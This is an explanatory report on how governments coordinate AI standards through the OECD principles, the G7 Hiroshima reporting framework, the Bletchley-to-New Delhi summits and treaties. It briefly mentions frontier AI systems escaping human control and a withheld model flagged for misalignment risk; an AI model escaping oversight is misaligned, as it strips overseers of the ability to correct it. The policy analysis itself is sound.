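# How governments coordinate AI standards through summits, the OECD and bilateral agreements

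## What is AI standards coordination, and which forums do it?

AI standards coordination is the effort by governments to make their rules, tests and reporting requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) compatible with one another. In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI. Governments have since added a G7 code of conduct for AI developers, a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, a network of public bodies that test AI models, talks at the United Nations, and memoranda between pairs of countries. Almost all of this is soft law, meaning agreed texts that carry a political expectation but no legal obligation. No treaty on AI binds governments worldwide. The first international treaty on AI, a 2024 Council of Europe convention,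 was not yet in force in December 2026.

### Why governments coordinate

A company usually builds an advanced AI model in one country and offers it in many others. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports United Nations figures showing that the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Most governments are therefore dealing with models developed in other countries.

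The rules for such a model differ from place to place. The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, although in 2026 EU lawmakers postponed those duties by 16 months. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but creates no licensing requirement. One country's regulator may rate a system as low risk while another's rates it as high risk, and the developer may then have to go through two assessments. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing common technical formats for describing AI risk, treats this duplication as a trade barrier that hurts small firms most.

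Testing raises a similar difficulty, even between governments that want to know the same thing. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make a model misbehave. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that the governments at Bletchley Park commissioned, explains that the makeup of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model can all change the result significantly. Two governments could therefore test the same model, reach opposite verdicts, and be unable to tell how much of the disagreement came from their methods.

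Governments also worry about losing business to countries with laxer rules. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University argues that if one country demands strict stress-testing and another does not, a developer can move its work to the second, and the first loses the business without making anyone safer. Marwala names no developer that has done this, so the argument rests on incentives. The worry can still affect what governments will sign. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Council of Europe convention in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, suggests that many governments hesitate to limit their own freedom to regulate while competitors make no similar commitment.

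Governments that coordinate on AI standards usually aim for interoperability, which does not require them all to pass the same law. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes it as structuring laws so that AI models, services and compliance procedures can carry over from one jurisdiction to another. For example, a regulator might accept a foreign test report and still apply its own penalties.

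### Three meanings of "standard"

Diplomats, testers and engineers all use the word "standard", and they mean different things by it.

Diplomats often use "standard" to mean a shared principle. The OECD, for example, describes its 2019 text on AI as an intergovernmental standard. One principle in the text is that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down an AI system that risks causing undue harm. Each government decides how companies should prove that their systems meet that principle.

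For the people who test models, a standard is an agreed way to run an evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves) or to report the results. For example, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announces a list of practices for automated evaluations that bodies from ten governments agree on, along with questions they have not settled. Reporting can also follow a shared method, as when companies in several countries answer the same questionnaire about how they manage risk.

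Engineers and auditors use "standard" to mean a technical standard, a detailed and usually voluntary specification from a standards body. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose members are national standards organisations. It sets requirements for the management system an organisation uses to oversee its development and use of AI, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. Tech Policy Press' *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* cites counts of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and over 600 soft-law programmes.

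Two governments can endorse the same safety principle and still run incompatible tests. They can also agree on a test that one requires by law and the other leaves to companies. Connecting principles, tests and legal requirements takes deliberate work, and the OECD text includes a call for governments to promote global technical standards.

### From summit declaration to treaty

The texts that governments agree on also differ in legal weight. Summit declarations, memoranda of understanding, OECD Recommendations and treaties offer progressively more detail or follow-up, but only treaties create obligations under international law.

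Leaders or ministers endorse a summit declaration on behalf of their governments. The declaration is not legally binding, but a government that ignores it risks criticism and some loss of credibility. A memorandum of understanding is usually between two governments or agencies and names particular tasks, such as sharing research or testing a model together. *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, guidance from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), classifies both joint communiqués and memoranda as political commitments that create no legal rights or obligations.

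Wording helps distinguish a treaty from a memorandum. Under the Australian guidance, a treaty has "parties" that "shall" do things, while a memorandum has "participants" that "will" do them. Under the ministry's model memorandum, either side can leave on six months' written notice, and the two governments settle disputes by consultation, not through a tribunal. A document's legal status depends on what the governments intended, so the title alone does not determine it. Outsiders may also find a memorandum's terms hard to check. The United Kingdom, for example, does not publish its memoranda or register them with the United Nations, according to *FAQs Researching Treaties*, a guide from Inner Temple Library, a London law library.

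An OECD Recommendation goes through a more formal process. The organisation's governing Council adopts it, and governments outside the OECD may also sign up, so its "adherents" can include non-members. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is the legal text that contains the OECD's AI principles. Adherents make a political commitment and are expected to do their best to carry it out, and an OECD committee must report periodically on implementation. The text provides no penalty for a government that falls short, as the law firm White & Case notes in *AI Watch*, and leaves enforcement to each adherent. For AI, OECD members chose a Recommendation over the stronger instrument available, a Decision, which legally binds every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted it.

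Joining a treaty normally takes two steps. A government signs to show support, then ratifies, often after a vote in parliament, and becomes a party. Even before ratifying, a signatory must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Once the treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the general rules on breach. A breach is material, roughly, if a party rejects the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. The other party to a two-country treaty may then suspend or end it. In a treaty with many members, the remaining parties can do so if they all agree, and a state that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Courts, inspections and sanctions exist only where states have provided for them.

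One example is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU, and it lets countries outside Europe join many of its treaties. The negotiations took roughly two years, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) by the Berlin think tank GPPi. The convention had 21 signatories by June 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the EU.

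Parties must address the risks of AI in private companies as well as in public bodies, but they may choose how. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that the EU will do this through its AI Act, while Norway will apply the convention's principles to private actors and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". A conference of the parties would interpret the convention and monitor how states carry it out. According to Portfolio, the conference would not be a court and could not impose sanctions.

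None of this has started, because the convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed, according to the Council of Europe. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026. On 28 October, Bosnia and Herzegovina became the first Council of Europe member state to ratify, according to the organisation's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). Its November list, with entries up to 9 November, shows no third ratification, so the convention cannot take effect before March 2027.

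### The forums

Governments do this work in several places, with overlapping membership. The table gives the main ones.

| Forum | Start | Who takes part | Main output on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 1961 | 38 member states; 47 adherents to the AI principles in May 2024, including the EU | Recommendation, company reporting framework |
| G7 | 1975 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU attending | Leaders' statements, Hiroshima code |
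| Summit series | November 2023 | Governments that each host invites | Declarations, company pledges |
| The Network | November 2024 | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US | Shared evaluation methods |
| United Nations | 1945 | 193 member states | Resolutions, Global Dialogue, scientific panel |
| Council of Europe | 1949 | 46 member states; some treaties open to others | AI convention |
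| Bilateral agreements | Various; UK–US testing memorandum, April 2024 | Two governments or agencies | Memoranda, joint work |

The OECD is a permanent organisation with its own staff, where governments compare policies and agree on common texts. It also runs the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which governments launched in 2020 and merged into the OECD's work in 2024. GPAI has had 46 members since Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. The G7 is an informal group of large advanced economies with a presidency that changes every year. Its 2023 Hiroshima code is a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD runs the questionnaire those organisations use to publish what they do.

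The summit series has no charter or fixed membership. Each host sets the agenda, and the summit's name has changed with it, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together AI institutes and similar bodies, which test advanced models or develop ways of testing them. Its members founded it as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it in December 2025 and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

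The United Nations has the widest membership. All 193 member states had a seat at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to include them all. A separate 40-member scientific panel provides evidence to the Dialogue and declined to recommend policies in its first report. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, also develops technical standards.

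Bilateral agreements have no central institution, and each depends on the two governments that signed it. China is meanwhile building a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a planned headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it.

### Timeline, 2019 to December 2026

- **May 2019:** The OECD Council adopts the Recommendation on AI. G20 leaders welcome principles drawn from it the following month.
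- **June 2020:** Governments launch GPAI.
- **October 2023:** The G7 publishes the Hiroshima code.
- **November 2023:** The United Kingdom hosts the Bletchley Park summit. The OECD revises its definition of an AI system.
- **April 2024:** The United Kingdom and the United States sign a memorandum on testing advanced AI models.
- **May 2024:** The OECD updates its principles, and South Korea and the United Kingdom co-host the Seoul summit.
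- **July 2024:** GPAI and the OECD combine their AI work.
- **September 2024:** The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature. UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact, which commits them to a global dialogue on AI.
- **November 2024:** AI institutes and similar bodies from ten governments found the Network.
- **February 2025:** France hosts the Paris summit. The OECD launches the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code.
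- **August 2025:** The UN General Assembly sets up the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel.
- **December 2025:** The Network takes its present name.
- **February 2026:** India hosts the New Delhi summit.
- **May 2026:** The OECD's reporting framework receives an update around the G7 digital ministers' meeting. The EU ratifies the Council of Europe convention.
- **July 2026:** The UN holds the first Global Dialogue. The Network publishes guidance for third-party evaluators, and 29 countries sign the agreement on China's proposed organisation.
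- **October 2026:** Bosnia and Herzegovina ratifies the Council of Europe convention.
- **December 2026:** The convention remains out of force. The next UN dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and the next summit in the Bletchley series in Geneva the same year.

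## What do the OECD principles and reporting scheme ask for?

The OECD coordinates AI policy mainly through two instruments. Its 2019 Recommendation sets out general principles for governments and the organisations that build or use AI. Its reporting framework is a questionnaire in which companies and other organisations describe how they manage the risks of their AI systems. Participation is voluntary, and the OECD does not verify their answers.

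### The 2019 principles

The OECD began policy work on AI in 2016. In 2018 its digital policy committee set up a group of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and the OECD Council adopted the Recommendation in May 2019, according to the OECD's background note. The process took about a year, roughly half as long as negotiating the Council of Europe's convention, and governments did not have to ratify the Recommendation. All 36 OECD members at the time signed up at once, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, as AIhub reported in *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

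The first half of the text contains five principles for "AI actors". This term covers anyone who plays an active part in the life of an AI system, including an organisation that only uses a system somebody else built.

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: people should steer AI towards results that benefit society and the environment, such as lower inequality.
- The rule of law, human rights and democratic values: AI actors should respect privacy, fairness and labour rights, and should keep humans able to oversee their systems.
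- Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should be able to challenge its output.
- Robustness, security and safety: systems should work without unreasonable risk in normal use and under foreseeable misuse.
- Accountability: AI actors should keep track of the data, processes and decisions behind a system, so that others can investigate it, and should manage risk at every stage.

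Under the transparency principle, a bank that uses an AI system to help reject a loan application should give the applicant enough information to contest the decision. The text does not specify how much is enough. Information should be "appropriate to the context", and AI actors need to explain the data and logic behind a decision only "where feasible and useful". Most of the principles have similar qualifiers. These let governments with strict AI laws and governments with none endorse the same text, but they also make it hard to show that anyone has broken a principle.

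The second half of the Recommendation covers public policy. It says governments should invest in AI research, widen access to data and computing power, adapt their rules to AI, prepare workers for changes in their jobs, and cooperate with other countries. Some of this advice is mild. For example, governments need only "consider" long-term public investment in research. The advice on rules is the most relevant to coordination. Governments should use controlled environments to test AI systems before scaling them up, base rules on outcomes so that organisations have some choice of method, and work with other jurisdictions to make their policies interoperable. They should also develop indicators that allow comparison between countries.

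Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed principles drawn from the Recommendation. The G20 includes China, India and Russia, which are not OECD members. Welcoming the principles did not make a country an adherent, however, and the OECD does not report on how non-adherents apply them. The number of adherents has grown slowly, from 42 originally to 47 in 2024, and the OECD still gave that figure in August 2026.

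### The definition of an AI system and the 2024 update

The Recommendation defines "AI system" because governments can agree that AI systems should be safe and still disagree about which software that covers. The OECD Council revised the definition in November 2023, and an AI system is now a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs may be predictions, recommendations, decisions or content, and they can affect physical or virtual environments.

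The OECD added the word "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and similar material. The new wording allows for objectives that nobody has stated explicitly and for input from machines as well as people. The OECD also added that systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

The definition applies regardless of how powerful or dangerous a system is, so it covers both a spam filter that has learned from examples and a frontier AI model. A shared definition gives governments the same starting point, but each still has to decide which AI systems to regulate and how strictly. The EU's AI Act uses a very similar definition.

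The Council revised the principles themselves in May 2024. The changes included:

- a call to address misinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression
- attention to misuse, whether deliberate or accidental, and to uses that the developer did not intend
- clearer guidance on what information AI actors should disclose
- the expectation that people can override, repair or retire a system that behaves in undesired ways
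- cooperation on risk with suppliers, users and others along the supply chain
- an explicit reference to environmental sustainability
- a stronger call for governments to make their AI policies compatible, given the growing number of them

The update also moved the passages on traceability and risk management to the accountability principle. Several of the new themes reappear in the reporting framework as questions that organisations have to answer with specifics about their own practice.

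### How the OECD follows up

The OECD's digital policy committee first reported to the Council on implementation in 2024. It concluded that adherents were applying the Recommendation and that the Recommendation was a useful reference for national policymaking. The committee consists of government delegates, so governments were assessing their own implementation, without an outside reviewer. The report also gave adherents' views of the main opportunities and risks of advanced AI and proposed the changes that the Council adopted that May. The next report is due by May 2029, five years after the revision, and later ones at least every ten years.

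Between reports, the OECD gathers information through its AI Policy Observatory, a website it launched in February 2020. The observatory has a database of national strategies, laws and programmes, which governments can add to and update. A government drafting a rule can look up what others have done, and researchers can compare countries. The database is more useful for finding policies than for judging them, since a strategy can be listed even if no one has carried it out.

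The OECD also tries to give governments common definitions of AI incidents and hazards. An *incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. A *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. For example, it is an incident if a hospital's diagnostic system misses a disease and a patient is harmed, but a hazard if staff notice the fault before anyone relies on the system.

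An online monitor applies these labels to news reports. One entry, the OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), concerns a model that the AI company Anthropic decided not to release to the public, citing misalignment and cybersecurity risks. The entry includes an AI-generated summary, an explanation of its classification, and a warning that the monitor's information does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

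At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann reported that AI incidents and hazards in the media had risen from an average of 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. These figures count press coverage, and the rise could reflect more harm, wider use of AI or greater interest among journalists. The OECD has also published a common framework for reporting incidents, which could eventually give governments better data than news stories.

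GPAI extends this cooperation to governments outside the OECD. According to the OECD, its members include Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore, which take part on an equal footing with OECD countries. GPAI has expert centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo.

GPAI's Council of ministers and senior officials met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, chaired by ministers from Singapore and South Korea. The Council's statement (GPAI, 2026) sets out a work plan that includes live data on computing capacity and AI investment, analysis of agentic AI (systems that can carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision), and a policy toolkit for countries inside and outside the partnership. Members also want more organisations to use the reporting framework. The statement gives no deadlines or measurable targets. GPAI membership has one practical effect on companies, because organisations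 in member countries may submit reports under the Hiroshima code.

### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, during Japan's presidency, after generative AI had spread quickly. The resulting code asks developers to take 11 actions, including identifying and reducing risks before and after release, publishing information about what their systems can and cannot do, protecting their systems against theft and attack, helping users recognise AI-generated content, and supporting technical standards. The code does not provide for inspections.

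In March 2024, G7 ministers committed in the Trento Declaration to monitoring how organisations apply the code. They turned to the OECD for a method, as the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) explains. The OECD drafted a questionnaire and piloted it that summer. Twenty organisations in ten countries took part, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025, with a first deadline in mid-April.

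An organisation can submit a report if it is based in an OECD country, a GPAI member country or a jurisdiction that adheres to the AI principles. The Indian technology company Infosys, for example, can take part because India belongs to GPAI. The scheme is closed to organisations based in China, which belongs to none of these groups. Developers, companies that use AI, consultancies and research bodies may all report.

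Version 1 of the questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. The table paraphrases one question from each section, as given in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*.

| Section | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | How do you test whether a model is ready to leave development? |
| Risk management and information security | How do you protect unreleased model weights (the learned values that make a model work)? |
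| Transparency reporting | Do you publish documents about your systems' abilities and limits? |
| Governance and incident management | Do you train staff in your risk policies? |
| Content authentication and provenance | How can users tell that they are dealing with AI? |
| Safety research and investment | What research do you support on security, bias and other problems? |
| Human and global interests | Do you support AI education or projects for public benefit? |

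Respondents answered most questions in free text of any length, then ticked a box to confirm that the information was accurate. The OECD's questionnaire takes about three to four hours to complete, according to an estimate on a page from the pilot of the current version.

The OECD then publishes the whole report on its website under the organisation's name. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff first check that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question, and that its links work. They do not assess the substance of the answers. According to its reports page, the OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publication. Organisations that complete the process can appear under the "HAIP Brand" (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process). The OECD stresses that this is neither an endorsement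 nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

The pilot rules allow the OECD to penalise an organisation by removing it from the brand page if it gave inaccurate information, acted inconsistently with its report, or went more than a year without filing a new one. A missed deadline is easy to detect, but staff do not examine the substance of reports, so the OECD would probably learn of a false statement only if a customer, journalist or employee pointed it out.

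### One question, three answers

The questionnaire is partly meant to let readers compare organisations. The first question in version 1 is about how organisations define and classify AI risks, including "unreasonable" ones. It is a good test of whether readers can make such comparisons, because every AI developer has to decide this. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all answered it in reports dated 15 April 2025.

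OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company scores models on their dangerous capabilities. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying a model that scores "High", and before further developing one that scores "Critical". It also sorts risks by likelihood and impact into those it can accept, those it must reduce and those it considers unacceptable. It lists eight areas of particular concern, including cyberattacks, privacy and bias.

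Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question with a single sentence that refers readers to part of the company's online Transparency Hub. Most of its other answers take the same form.

A potential customer who read only the two reports would learn a good deal about OpenAI's risk categories and nothing about Anthropic's. This does not show that Anthropic manages risk less carefully, since the company could have described its approach just as fully on its own site. But a company can edit a web page after it files a report, so someone who follows the link in late 2026 cannot be sure of seeing what Anthropic was referring to in April 2025.

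Two full answers can also be hard to compare. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) names three capabilities that the company tracks closely: helping someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and completing expert-level tasks autonomously. Like OpenAI, Microsoft uses the ratings "high" and "critical". Microsoft reports that both ratings lead to further review and safeguards before deployment, whereas OpenAI's "Critical" also restricts further development. Microsoft would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Neither company's answer gives the test result that would put a model in either category, so a reader cannot tell whether a "high" model at one would also be "high" at the other.

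A later question in the same section was whether organisations use incident reports to help identify risks. The form allowed only yes or no, and all three companies answered yes. The answers are easy to compare but give very little information about what each company does with the reports.

### What researchers found in the first reports

The first 19 organisations submitted reports between February and April 2025, and the OECD published them soon afterwards. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* calls them the first tangible outcome of the scheme, and its *Shaping trustworthy AI* summarises the main patterns. Large companies tended to focus on risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on their own sector. Companies that sell to consumers often published documents about their models, but those that sell to other businesses tended to share such information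 privately with clients. Few organisations had adopted technical means of labelling AI-generated content, and openness about training data varied widely.

In September 2025 the OECD released a fuller analysis of 20 submissions, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, by Perset and Fialho Esposito. In its announcement, the OECD (2025) said many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including using AI tools to study how models behave. These conclusions rest on the organisations' own accounts. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, the journalist Frank Hersey (2025) noted that the reports varied widely, partly because the form was loosely structured, and found that many companies cited EU legislation as an influence on their policies. If EU legislation did shape those policies, the responses may reflect binding law as much as the voluntary code.

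The most thorough outside study is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. The researchers read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, ran a survey that drew 110 responses, and interviewed people who had helped design the framework, civil society representatives and staff at AI companies. Unlike earlier researchers, they sought out organisations that had chosen not to report and people who knew little about the scheme. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers do not represent the AI industry as a whole. Brookings discloses that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which had all submitted reports, are donors, and that one of the study's authors later joined Amazon Web Services, but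 says donations did not influence the findings.

The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues list 10 pages for the Japanese AI company ABEJA, 18 for Hitachi and 23 for Amazon. Eighteen of the 24 organisations had at least 250 employees, and 16 came from Japan or the United States. The reports also differed in scope. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the rest took a mixed or different approach. TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services firm, marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

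Bogen and colleagues attribute part of the vagueness to the questions. Many were variants of "does your organisation do this?", which a company can answer without explaining how. Companies mentioned privacy policies, for instance, but seldom described how they remove personal details from training data. Most reports also left it unclear whether a practice was in place or only planned. Companies described safety tests without giving error rates or other results.

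The researchers found that several developers of the most capable models gave broad descriptions or relied on links to their own documents, even though these companies have the staff to answer in detail and face the closest public scrutiny. Smaller organisations, which had fewer documents to link to, more often answered the questions directly, though some of them treated the report partly as advertising.

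Organisations told the OECD that filling in the questionnaire helped them coordinate internally and clarify who was responsible for what. A firm with few written procedures might discover gaps, and one with many might find that its legal, security and product teams described the same process differently. This could improve risk management even if nobody outside the firm read the report. But neither the OECD's work nor the Brookings study measured whether any organisation's AI systems became safer as a result.

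Awareness was another weakness, as about half of the survey respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Of the 17 organisations that had helped develop it through a task force, fewer than half had submitted a report. By early 2026, 57 countries and one region had joined the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which backs the G7's work, but organisations from 13 of those countries, including Indonesia, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, appeared to be ineligible to report. The group has continued to meet, and it adopted an action plan in Tokyo in March 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page from the US non-profit Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP).

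### Version 2.0 and the second round of reports

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris, after testing the new form with organisations from seven countries. In its 2026 press release, the OECD says the revision is meant to bring in small and medium-sized firms and organisations other than the developers of large models.

Respondents now begin the form by stating whether they develop models, build applications or deploy AI. The form then indicates which questions suit each role, and tick-boxes replace much of the free text. In the section on risk classification, for example, organisations can tick a box to show that they keep an internal list of risk types, or that they require extra safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous capability threshold. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* then includes a required question on how they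 decide when a severe risk becomes "unreasonable". Organisations without formal thresholds may describe their decision process instead.

These changes address some of the problems in the 2025 answers. A box for capability thresholds would make it easy to see that OpenAI and Microsoft have them, and readers of Anthropic's report would find the answer on the form itself. The box would not show whether two companies set their thresholds at the same level. The new form also includes questions on agentic AI, interactions between AI agents and testing in different languages. Organisations that use outside red teams must indicate whether a national AI institute took part.

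Companies that file reports also helped rewrite the form. IT Brief Australia reported that Microsoft contributed to the informal OECD-led task force that developed version 2.0. The companies' involvement probably produced questions that they are able and willing to answer. It also gives them some influence over which questions the OECD leaves out.

The OECD's 2026 launch notice lists more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete the new form, from large companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and the French AI developer Mistral AI to small French start-ups. The OECD accepts reports at any time, but asked organisations to submit by 1 September if they wanted to feature in its next analysis.

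The OECD's table of reports is a first indication of how many followed through. On 30 November 2026 it contained 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. The OECD published 31 of the new reports on a single day, 2 October, after publishing none in the previous nine months. At least 15 of the 25 organisations from the first round had reported again, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ten of the new reports came from French organisations, none of which had taken part in 2025, so France's G7 presidency and the launch in Paris may have helped recruit them.

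Fewer than half of the organisations that pledged in May had a 2026 report in the table by the end of November. Amazon, Mistral AI and the Japanese telecoms group SoftBank were among those missing. SoftBank's latest report dated from April 2025, although the pilot rules allow no more than 12 months between submissions. Meta and xAI, two large American developers, had not reported in either round. Voluntary reporting therefore covers several of the leading companies, but not all of them.

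### Does self-reporting reward good prose?

A sceptic can argue that a scheme like this favours whoever writes best. Companies choose what to include, the OECD does not verify it, and large firms can assign lawyers and communications staff to write it. A polished description of red-teaming then looks better than a blunt account from a company that tests more thoroughly but admits to problems. Admitting problems may even hurt a company if its competitors leave out their own failures. The vague and sometimes promotional answers in the first round support this argument.

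Supporters reply that comparable disclosure is a first step. The *HAIP Handbook* (2026), a University of Tokyo guide, presents the framework's openness and flexibility as reasons to use it, since organisations in different countries can take part without first agreeing on one set of laws, and readers can compare what they publish. Outsiders can also test written claims. If a company reports that independent experts examined a model and it later emerges that none did, the report is evidence against the company. Over time, annual reports could show whether practices have changed.

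The reply is reasonable, but it depends on somebody using the reports. Bogen and colleagues suggest two ways to encourage this. Organisations could state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, when, and with what findings. Governments and large customers could count a good report in an organisation's favour when they award contracts or funding. Either step would give companies a reason to be specific, which the scheme alone does not provide.

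Companies may resist stricter rules. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed people at 11 participating organisations, mostly Japanese companies along with four American ones, and some interviewees objected to scoring or ranking the reports. Bogen and colleagues warn that firms may oppose easier comparison if it would expose their weaknesses. Participation is voluntary, so a company that dislikes a new requirement can stop reporting. The OECD has so far made the form easier to complete and left others to check the answers.

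Version 2.0 helps more with comparing companies' answers than with verifying them. Two companies can both tick "internal red teaming" even if one spent three days on it and the other three months. The question about AI institutes may be more useful because an institute, as an outside body, could confirm whether it took part in the testing.

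## What did the AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi agree?

At four summits between November 2023 and February 2026, governments endorsed declarations on AI, obtained voluntary commitments from companies and started a regular scientific report on AI risks. The Bletchley Park and Seoul declarations concentrated on severe risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time. The Paris and New Delhi declarations focused more on investment, access and economic development. None of the four declarations is legally binding. The summit series also lacks the permanent staff and reporting committee that the OECD has for its AI Recommendation, so a promise made at one summit tends to lapse unless governments renew it at the next.

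| Summit | Governments behind the main texts | Missing or declined | What it started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None of those attending | International scientific report |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China | Company commitments on severe risk; plans for a network of AI institutes |
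| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | United States, United Kingdom | Platform for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Nigeria and Türkiye, which had endorsed the Bletchley text | Voluntary platforms and guidance |

### Bletchley Park: one text for the United States and China

The United Kingdom called the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, the governments attending agreed to a joint declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists China, the United States, Brazil, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia among them. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

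The governments agreed that deliberate misuse of frontier AI and systems that escape human control posed substantial risks. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit's main diplomatic achievement was probably that the United States and China, which compete to build such models, both endorsed this assessment.

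Their promises to act were looser. Governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. Each would build its own risk-based policies, and they expected these to differ with national circumstances and laws. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities. The declaration does not define an unacceptable level of risk, and the only date it gives is for the next meeting, in 2024.

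It also gives an early answer on where governments should do this work. The text refers five times to working in or through existing forums and other relevant initiatives, and never to a treaty. Future summits were to be one of these channels.

On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China met to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on tests. The United Kingdom also launched its AI Safety Institute during the summit period, as the government told Parliament, and commissioned a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI from the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

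### Seoul: governments plan thresholds

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit six months later. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the declaration and annexed statement on safety science that leaders agreed to, and the longer statement that ministers endorsed the next day.

The leaders represented the same group that had joined the Bletchley statement on testing, ten countries and the EU. They treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as equal goals. The annex set out ways for their AI institutes to cooperate, including sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building evaluations together. The leaders also said they aimed to form an international network, which launched in November 2024.

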